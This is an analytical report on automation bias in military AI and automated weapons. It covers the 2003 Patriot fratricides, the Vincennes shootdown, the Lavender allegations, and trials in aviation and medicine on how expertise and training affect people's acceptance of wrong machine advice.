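The officers' answers are probably a good guide to policy, because war-college graduates help decide which systems the armed forces develop and how they introduce them and train people to use them. The ratings suggest that such officers would more readily support AI for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and would resist a system that takes people out of the decision. They might also want proof of a system's precision before buying it.

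The ratings are a much weaker guide to whether an officer would catch an error. The officers sensibly trusted a precise system more than an imprecise one, but calibrated reliance also requires judging individual recommendations. An officer can correctly place more trust in a system that is right 95% of the time than in one that is right 80% of the time, and can still accept every mistake the better system makes.

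Officers trusted AI more when people kept some control over it, presumably because they expected those people to stop its mistakes. That trust is justified only if those people do stop them. If a commander relies on an analyst's check of a target, and the analyst assumes the commander will check it again, shared control could make both of them less careful.

Because of rank, soldiers' use of a system can also differ from their opinion of it. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms their subordinates follow, and that people sometimes trust a machine because they have seen others rely on it. A commander's approval of a system may therefore affect an analyst's daily reliance on it more than the analyst's private doubts do.

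## Accident investigations and reports from operations

Officers in experiments and surveys have mostly been wary of AI, but crews in combat have relied on automated systems with fatal results. In 2003, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after the system displayed missiles that did not exist. Writers on automation bias often contrast these cases with the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though the ship's computers had tracked it correctly. The investigations suggest that the Patriot crews trusted their system too readily, largely because the Army had taught them to, but give much less support to the idea that the *Vincennes* crew distrusted theirs.

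### The British Tornado

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

The best source on the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado began descending towards its nearby base. Its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They signalled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

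The computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track, so the missing reply was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The British board of inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have stopped that signal too.

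The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The Patriot crew's best remaining option was to wait. The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

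False alarms were a serious risk because the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 1,000 friendly aircraft descend near a battery for every anti-radiation missile the enemy fires, and that the software flags 99% of the missiles and 1% of the aircraft. The probability that an alarm is real is then

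$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

Even a 9% chance of dying might justify firing at the last moment. But a crew who knew the chance was that low would have good reason to use the rest of their minute before firing, while a crew who had learned to trust the symbol would see no reason to wait.

### The American F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders tried to prevent another, but a second one followed. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped assess both accidents.

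On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the order had the effect of a command to fire. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed while returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004).

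Hawley had given a slightly different account earlier in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), where he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, the false track did not come from the aircraft, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

In both accounts, the officer believed a false report but did not knowingly approve a launch. Better judgement about the track or a clear reminder of which mode the batteries were in might have saved the pilot. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

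### Defaults, doctrine and crew experience

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous and mistakes more likely. According to Hawley, the Army's guidance originally told crews not to use automatic mode. This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step. According to a Georgetown case study by Kahn and colleagues, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

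Hawley had warned against this course in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The early warning makes his explanation more convincing than one devised after the accidents, although he is also judging an institution that ignored his advice.

The Army made matters worse after 1991 by reducing its Patriot crews' experience and training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

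The British report calls the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while The Register quotes a description of inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology. Both can be true, because a crew can pass every required drill without having seen many ambiguous tracks. The Army's board criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. It also said that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

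The equipment was a factor as well as the crews' training. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, thought Patriot had too much autonomy. The panel also criticised the performance of combat identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

The crews most needed practice in recognising Patriot's particular mistakes, which a general education in AI would probably not have given them. More time operating the system might not have helped either if it had nearly always seemed right. The Army's confidence came partly from Patriot's reputation in 1991, so even soldiers who had never seen it fire could learn to trust it too much.

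### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, can track and identify threats and, like Patriot, fire at them automatically if its operators allow it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how organisations using similar technology can encourage different errors. They argue that the Army biased its Patriot crews towards relying on the system, through default settings, drills and the memory of success in 1991, while the Navy biased its Aegis crews towards human judgement.

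Several qualified officers and sailors on an Aegis ship take part in identifying a contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues also cite a warning in a Navy training manual that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction. According to the manual, sailors are responsible for the result and should keep learning until their actions are almost second nature.

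The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about staffing. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. Its warning about faulty equipment also ends with a rule that sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct reply. A crew following that rule in Kuwait would probably have fired on the Tornado.

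The two services also had different missions. Patriot crews in Iraq were mainly expecting ballistic missiles, which leave little time for several people to discuss a track, so the Army had a practical reason to automate more. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces both the Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents to the way the armed forces acquire and develop software. With so few accidents, it is hard to separate the effects of training, mission and software.

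### What Aegis showed the *Vincennes* crew

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing some 290 people.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian plane climbing after take-off. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) confirms the climb but not the identification. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so a crew member had to enter it, and the first entry was "unknown, assumed enemy".

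| Information | Recorded system data | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbed steadily to about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending in the final moments |
| Identification signal | Only Mode III, code 6760 | Also Mode II, code 1100, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Aircraft type | Aegis could not determine it | F-14 |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | Away from the line that airliners normally followed |

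The recorded signal was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, since military aircraft can also send Mode III. The false Mode II signal came from a separate indicator that did not automatically follow a moving aircraft. The sailor using it had selected the airliner's track, but for almost 90 seconds the indicator kept monitoring the area around Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

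The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the track on the large screens. From then on, anyone who looked at those screens saw the label the crew had mistakenly added. One screen also showed the airway as a single line, which made it harder to see that an aircraft a few miles from the centre was still well inside the airway.

The altitude error is the best evidence that the crew disregarded correct data. The large screens could not show altitude, but the sailor who reported the descent should have seen a steady climb on his console's small readout. Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack he expected. The investigators also thought he might have confused altitude with range, or called out ranges that others mistook for altitudes.

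The officer advising the captain on air threats had a readout in front of him but did not check it. He said he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable. The captain was following the gunboats on the large screen and normally left the readouts to operators better trained to use them.

The two officers relied too much on their colleagues, much as the Patriot crews relied too much on a machine. Algorithm aversion is a poor description of this, because Aegis made no recommendation for the officers to reject and neither of them said he distrusted its data. Investigators could not recover a record of what the captain and his two main advisers had done at their consoles.

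The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. General George Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report probably did not decide the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings.

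A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, provides a rough comparison. Two of its crew recalled judging the aircraft to be a flight carrying pilgrims, and its captain decided that it was not a threat, which shows that people could read the data correctly. However, the aircraft was not flying directly towards the *Sides*, and the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle, so the comparison does not show that the *Vincennes* had a worse crew.

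Summaries of the case may differ partly because the Pentagon's first account was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found it was climbing and inside the corridor.

### Lavender and the 20-second claim

Allegations from recent wars are more serious but rest on much less evidence. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample, although it knew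 that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

The Israeli army disputes this description, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The army's account does not establish how long the examinations took in practice. The 20 seconds could be the time taken by one step of a longer process, and the six officers may not represent every unit or month of the war.

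Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the reported Israeli systems as a case study. They argue that such software can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. Their concern is reasonable, but it describes Israeli practice only if the reports are accurate.

In Shereshevsky's experiments, Israeli personnel were warier of AI than of human intelligence officers. He objects that legal scholars often assume, without empirical evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp AI output. His objection concerns psychology, however, and the reported review times could still be accurate.

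If the sources are right about the error rate, automation bias may not be the main problem. Officers who know that one identification in ten is wrong and still approve them all are accepting a known rate of mistakes, or obeying superiors who have accepted it, rather than overestimating the system's accuracy. They would learn nothing new from training that teaches them AI makes errors.

The deadline also differed from the one in Kuwait, where the Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit them. Someone reviewing a name on a list faces no such immediate threat from it, so a 20-second review is more likely to result from the workload, an order or the reviewer's own choice.

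### Targeting in the war with Iran

There is little public evidence about how carefully people reviewed AI-supported targets in the war with Iran. In May 2026, Shereshevsky noted reports that decision-support systems had played a central role in American and Israeli operations. The rapid growth in Maven's users, which a Pentagon official linked to the war, also suggests that these systems were central.

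The reports and user figures don't show how long people spent on each recommendation, what share they rejected or how many wrong ones they caught. A user count includes people who never review a target. Strike requests in Maven need approval, but a recorded approval could follow an hour of study or just a single click. As of late 2026, these reports establish that armed forces used AI widely in targeting, but not whether officers reviewed its targets well or approved them without scrutiny.

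To attribute a confirmed strike on the wrong building to automation bias, investigators would need to know whether the software had recommended the building, and whether the reviewer had evidence against the recommendation and time to read it. If the software and the reviewer had both relied on an outdated map, the same strike would have occurred without automation bias.

### Counting only the failures

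Accident investigations cannot show how often crews make such errors. The Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, or 18%, involved friendly aircraft. The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. With so few engagements, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2% to 52%, even if each engagement were independent.

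The 18% also doesn't measure how often crews failed to catch false alarms, because it leaves out the alarms they correctly ignored. If crews fired on two aircraft because of false alarms, they missed half of those alarms if Patriot raised four during the war, but only 1% if it raised 200. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but these don't establish the total number of false alarms.

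Investigators also rarely study successes as closely as disasters. The crews who destroyed nine missiles may have trusted Patriot just as uncritically as those who shot down the aircraft. If so, investigators can learn from the accidents that this habit is dangerous, but not how often it causes harm or how many missiles would get through if crews checked the system more.

### Personal bias and orders

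It is also hard to tell from an accident whether a person was biased or following a procedure. Hawley's team concluded that Patriot crews had shown automation bias, but also that the crews had done what their training and command climate encouraged. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado clearly relied on the system more than it deserved, but this does not show that they were unusually trusting or that they would have fired under rules that told them to wait.

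Suppose two officers each approve 100 targets, spending 20 seconds on each. One doubts the software, but her commander has ordered her to clear the list within the hour. The other has no deadline and thinks the software is nearly always right. Their records would look identical. If each then had ten minutes per target, the first would probably start opening files and rejecting mistakes, while the second might carry on as before.

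Armies could run this comparison in exercises by planting errors and varying the deadline. If officers missed far fewer errors when they had more time, the procedure would be mostly to blame. If they still missed many, the cause would more likely be excessive trust, lack of skill or a habit of not checking. Interviews and written orders would help, but officers under investigation have reason to say they were following orders, and their superiors have reason to blame the officers.

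Patriot's later history suggests that both procedure and skill matter. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to approve each engagement explicitly, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that crews in later tests still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script and they met situations they had not trained for.

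## Trials of expertise and training in aviation, medicine and command tasks

The Patriot crews had completed the drills the Army required but had little practice recognising the system's mistakes. Whether experience protects an operator from automation bias may therefore depend on the kind of experience. Task expertise is skill at the job itself, such as telling vehicles apart in a satellite image. System experience is time spent using particular software. AI knowledge is a general understanding of how such software works and fails. An imagery analyst might have ten years of task expertise, three weeks of experience with Maven and half a day of lessons on machine learning.

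Trials in civilian professions suggest that task expertise reduces commission errors, though often not by enough to rely on. Experience with a system can make people less careful if the system nearly always works. Researchers have tested the effect of AI knowledge least, but physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still did much worse when a language model gave them wrong advice.

### Pilots, controllers and a targeting task

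Professional training does not by itself prevent commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation in which an engine caught fire and the pilots received a checklist instruction to shut down the other one. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% complied, even though their cockpit instruments contradicted the instruction, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Both groups knew how to handle an engine fire, so the difference probably came from how they received the advice.

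In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described a simulator study of pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Pilots with more flying hours have also spent more hours watching automation work properly, so task expertise and system experience grew together in these pilots and may have had opposite effects.

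The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that a sense of accountability prevents errors. In Skitka's experiments with students, by contrast, making participants accountable for accuracy did reduce errors. Pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so a reminder from a researcher may add little, and the same could be true of officers.

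Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. With imperfect automation, they also felt more confident that they could do the job unaided, so they had evidently noticed its flaws, but this did not keep their performance from falling.

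In another 2007 experiment, with a task much closer to military work, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people make targeting decisions in a simulated command post. Some versions of the software only organised the information, while others recommended a decision. When the software was usually right, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more if it had recommended a decision. A person who receives a recommendation can skip working out the answer from the data, and so may miss a chance to notice that something is wrong.

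### Radiologists at different levels of experience

Medicine provides the clearest comparisons of task expertise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Both the radiologists and the system used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

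In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 20 residents, doctors training in radiology. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented case reports with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The estimate was right in one version of each case and wrong in the other.

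The figures from Dratsch and colleagues, reported in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, measure how often readers chose the correct BI-RADS category. The figures from Dusunceli Atman and colleagues measure how often residents recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Fall in percentage points |
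|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Residents, early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Residents, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

When the software's advice was correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. A hospital that checked only its overall results while the software was working well would have little reason to value its experts above its beginners. Experience mattered more when the software was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those cases right.

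The advanced residents did far better, although they were still in training, perhaps partly because the mistakes were easier to spot. The wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents read descriptions of the findings instead of having to find them in an image. They also did not see ten correct suggestions in a row, which might have led them to trust the suggestions. With only ten residents in each group, a few unusual people could have changed the result a lot, but the gap between the groups is too large to dismiss.

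The residents' confidence in the AI helps explain the gap. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advanced residents' median rating was 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. Both groups saw the same software, but the advanced residents could tell which estimates to believe, as calibrated reliance requires, and were not simply more sceptical of AI.

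Both studies gave readers advice on every case, so neither measured how well they perform without it. The drops in the table therefore combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

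Beginners also gain more from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language model suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. It may therefore be sensible for a junior doctor to defer to an accurate system.

### Being told about automation bias

Training trials test whether people can learn to resist wrong advice without years of practice at the task. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two experiments with students who flew a simplified simulator. They used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map and watched gauges for dangerous readings. In the first experiment, half of the 80 students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that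 the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map could not.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who never had it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They made these errors even though they thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time. Its actual accuracy was about 94% on each measure.

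The students underestimated the aid but still followed 65% of its wrong instructions, each of which they could have caught by glancing at the gauges or the map. This is a problem for any course whose main message is that AI makes mistakes, since these students already knew that. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions did make fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. But the students who checked most would also have noticed the most mistakes, so their estimates may have resulted from checking rather than prompted it.

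The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67. They gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on one of the others, the students would have been better off without the aid. In air defence, one wrong identification can kill a friendly crew, so an aid could do more harm than good even if it raised the average score.

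In her second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they had to. The third group also had to check, but first heard that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

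| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Students had to check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Students had to check and learned about automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The explanation of automation bias helped, but students who had just heard it still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation rather than the order to check. If each kind of training had 32 crews (counting a student working alone as a crew), the gap between the first and last groups is about three times its standard error, and the gap between the last two groups is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Skitka reports both gaps as significant, but the published averages and spreads strongly support only the larger one.

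As expected under the attention account, none of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A trained person may stop to check a wrong instruction before acting on it, but when an alert is missing, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to keep watching the gauges while busy with the joystick.

Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not reduce either error, perhaps because a warning that appears every time doesn't indicate which instructions are wrong. Adding a second crew member did not help either. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs missed far more than that. The co-pilots had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, and each student may have assumed that the other was watching. Skitka notes that a parallel study with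 pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

### Practice with a system's failures

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared briefing people about a system's failures with having them experience those failures in training. Their 24 participants learned to run a simulated industrial process using an automated diagnostic aid. All of them knew that the aid could fail, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those who did later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, although they still did not check everything they should have.

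This is good evidence that experiencing failures makes people check more, but weaker evidence that it reduces commission errors, because a group of 24 is too small to measure a rare error well. The comparison also helps explain why system experience has mixed effects. An operator may stop checking after a hundred hours with software that never visibly fails, yet learn to check after one hour with well-chosen failures.

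Bahner and colleagues measured checking, while Skitka measured errors, so their results do not show which kind of training works better. An army could easily combine both kinds by first explaining automation bias and then exposing trainees to the system's mistakes.

### Physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of people with AI knowledge, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

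All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

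| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared, and correct first-choice diagnoses by about 37. The true effects could be smaller if physicians who noticed an error became distracted or began to doubt good advice as well.

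The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a fairly substantial course in AI. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to train a random half of the physicians and give both halves the same flawed advice.

The trial also lacked a group that worked without AI, so it is unclear how much harm the errors did. If these physicians would have scored 75% on their own, right advice would have raised their scores by about ten points and flawed advice would have lowered them by less than two. Most of the difference between the groups would then come from losing good advice. If they would have scored 85% on their own, nearly all of the difference would be harm from the flawed advice. The conclusion that the errors induced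 automation bias is plausible, but the scores alone cannot establish it.

AI knowledge may also be the wrong kind of knowledge for this task. A physician who knows that language models invent plausible answers has a reason to check every answer, but to identify the three wrong ones, the physician also has to know the disease or look it up.

### Warnings about particular recommendations

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), kept the AI training and gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

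Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small. The trial cannot show which cue helped, because the same physicians received both. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it pointed to particular recommendations, while the general accuracy figure applied equally to all of them.

The traffic light is also automated advice, so physicians who rely on it could make a new kind of commission error. It probably worked well here because the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so the three other models were unlikely to share them. If several models had learned the same mistake from similar data, they might all agree on a wrong diagnosis, and the light would show green. A military version would have the same weakness if it compared two target-recognition models trained on the same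 images.

Even so, the result suggests that people can use good information about where a system fails. Such information differs from Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which appeared beside both correct and incorrect instructions.

### Why reliable systems make errors harder to catch

A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but it can also make people less likely to catch each one. Lyell and Coiera found this pattern in their review. Kahn and colleagues call it a paradox, but two simple calculations make it less surprising.

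Suppose checking a recommendation takes two minutes and always reveals a mistake if there is one. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, an operator needs an average of 20 minutes of checking to find each mistake. That rises to 200 minutes if the system is wrong 1% of the time, and to about 33 hours at 0.1%. A busy operator will reasonably spend that time on something else, unless a single missed mistake would be disastrous.

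The other calculation concerns what operators learn from using the system. A system with accuracy $r$ has probability $r^n$ of making no mistakes in $n$ independent recommendations. After 50 recommendations, this probability is only 0.5% for a system that is right 90% of the time, so almost every operator will have had a chance to see it fail. It is about 61% for a system that is right 99% of the time, so most of its operators will not have seen it fail, however carefully they check.

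If they check only one recommendation in five, or ten of the 50, the chance that they find no mistakes rises to about 90%. Mistakes they don't check look like successes unless someone tells them otherwise. Checking less therefore makes the system appear more reliable, which seems to justify checking even less.

Dratsch and colleagues created a similar impression by making the first ten suggestions correct. Ten correct answers in a row are still reasonably compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, but a radiologist who has just seen them may trust the next suggestion much more than this record justifies.

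A more reliable system can be safer overall even if its operators miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose one system makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations and its operators miss 30% of them, while a better system makes 100 and its operators miss 80%. With the first system 300 mistakes get through, and with the second 80. But a commander who assumes the old miss rate still applies may wrongly expect operators to miss only 30 of the new system's mistakes.

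Most trials include far more errors than a good system would make, so they cannot measure how large this problem is. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the physicians' flawed cases. Participants who see that many errors have more chances to become suspicious than an operator whose software fails once in a thousand recommendations, so in this respect the trials probably understate how often people would miss a rare error in practice.

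### Which results apply to soldiers

The finding that task expertise helps people reject wrong advice probably applies to soldiers, because people who can work out the answer themselves can compare it with the advice. The West Point cadets' lower error rate fits this explanation, since they were also much better than the public at identifying aircraft. The mammography results suggest, however, that a senior analyst would still make many commission errors with a system they had come to trust.

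The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while a 20-person Maven cell would have 72 seconds per decision at the pace Army leaders hope to reach. An expert without time to examine the evidence cannot make much use of expertise and might do little better than a beginner.

Soldiers may also have fewer chances to become experts, since ten years of service could include much less useful practice than ten years of radiology. A radiologist reads the same kinds of image for years and can often check a reading against a later biopsy. A military analyst may never find out who was in a building, and may move to another post just as they become good at the work.

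Military tasks also differ from medical ones because an enemy can use decoys, camouflage and false signals to fool the software. A system that was right 99% of the time last month may do much worse once the enemy learns how it works, and operators who have learned to trust it could be slow to notice.

The results on training are harder to apply. Skitka tested her students straight after their training, so her experiment does not show whether the benefit would last through a deployment. The students also had gauges that were always accurate. Telling an analyst to check the software's output is less useful if the only things to check it against are an old photograph and an uncertain report.

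Practice with failures seems more promising for soldiers, but the failures have to resemble those of the system they will use. Crews who practise with software that mistakes lorries for missile launchers may learn to catch that mistake without getting better at noticing launchers the software has missed. An update can also make experienced operators' knowledge of the system's failures outdated by removing some mistakes and introducing others.

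## What the evidence implies for military training requirements

Many states have accepted that they should train people to resist automation bias, but only in non-binding texts that set no standard for trainees to reach. The trials suggest that such a standard would matter more than the number of hours taught. Trainees need practice with the mistakes of the system they will use, and instructors need to measure whether trainees follow wrong advice less often without rejecting good advice more often.

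### Current rules and their legal force

The most direct provision on training is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments from 2023. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This covers both analysts who use Maven and commanders who approve the targets. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, which works as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step to lower the risk of accidental war).

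Governments have also discussed automation bias in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should take "measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" and train operators and commanders to understand what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances. The UN's group of governmental experts had provisionally agreed on this draft by 18 December 2025. In the May 2025 draft, the measures were to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. The new wording adds prevention but drops detection, the part of the clause closest to a call for measuring the problem.

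The December wording may not be final. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a June 2026 version and two drafts of the final report, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September. In the previous day's debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias, without saying whether they included automation bias. The chair said he had amended one paragraph to ensure only that something "can be understood", because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. This matters for training because an army can meet the weaker standard by handing out a manual, but has to test people to find out whether they understood it.

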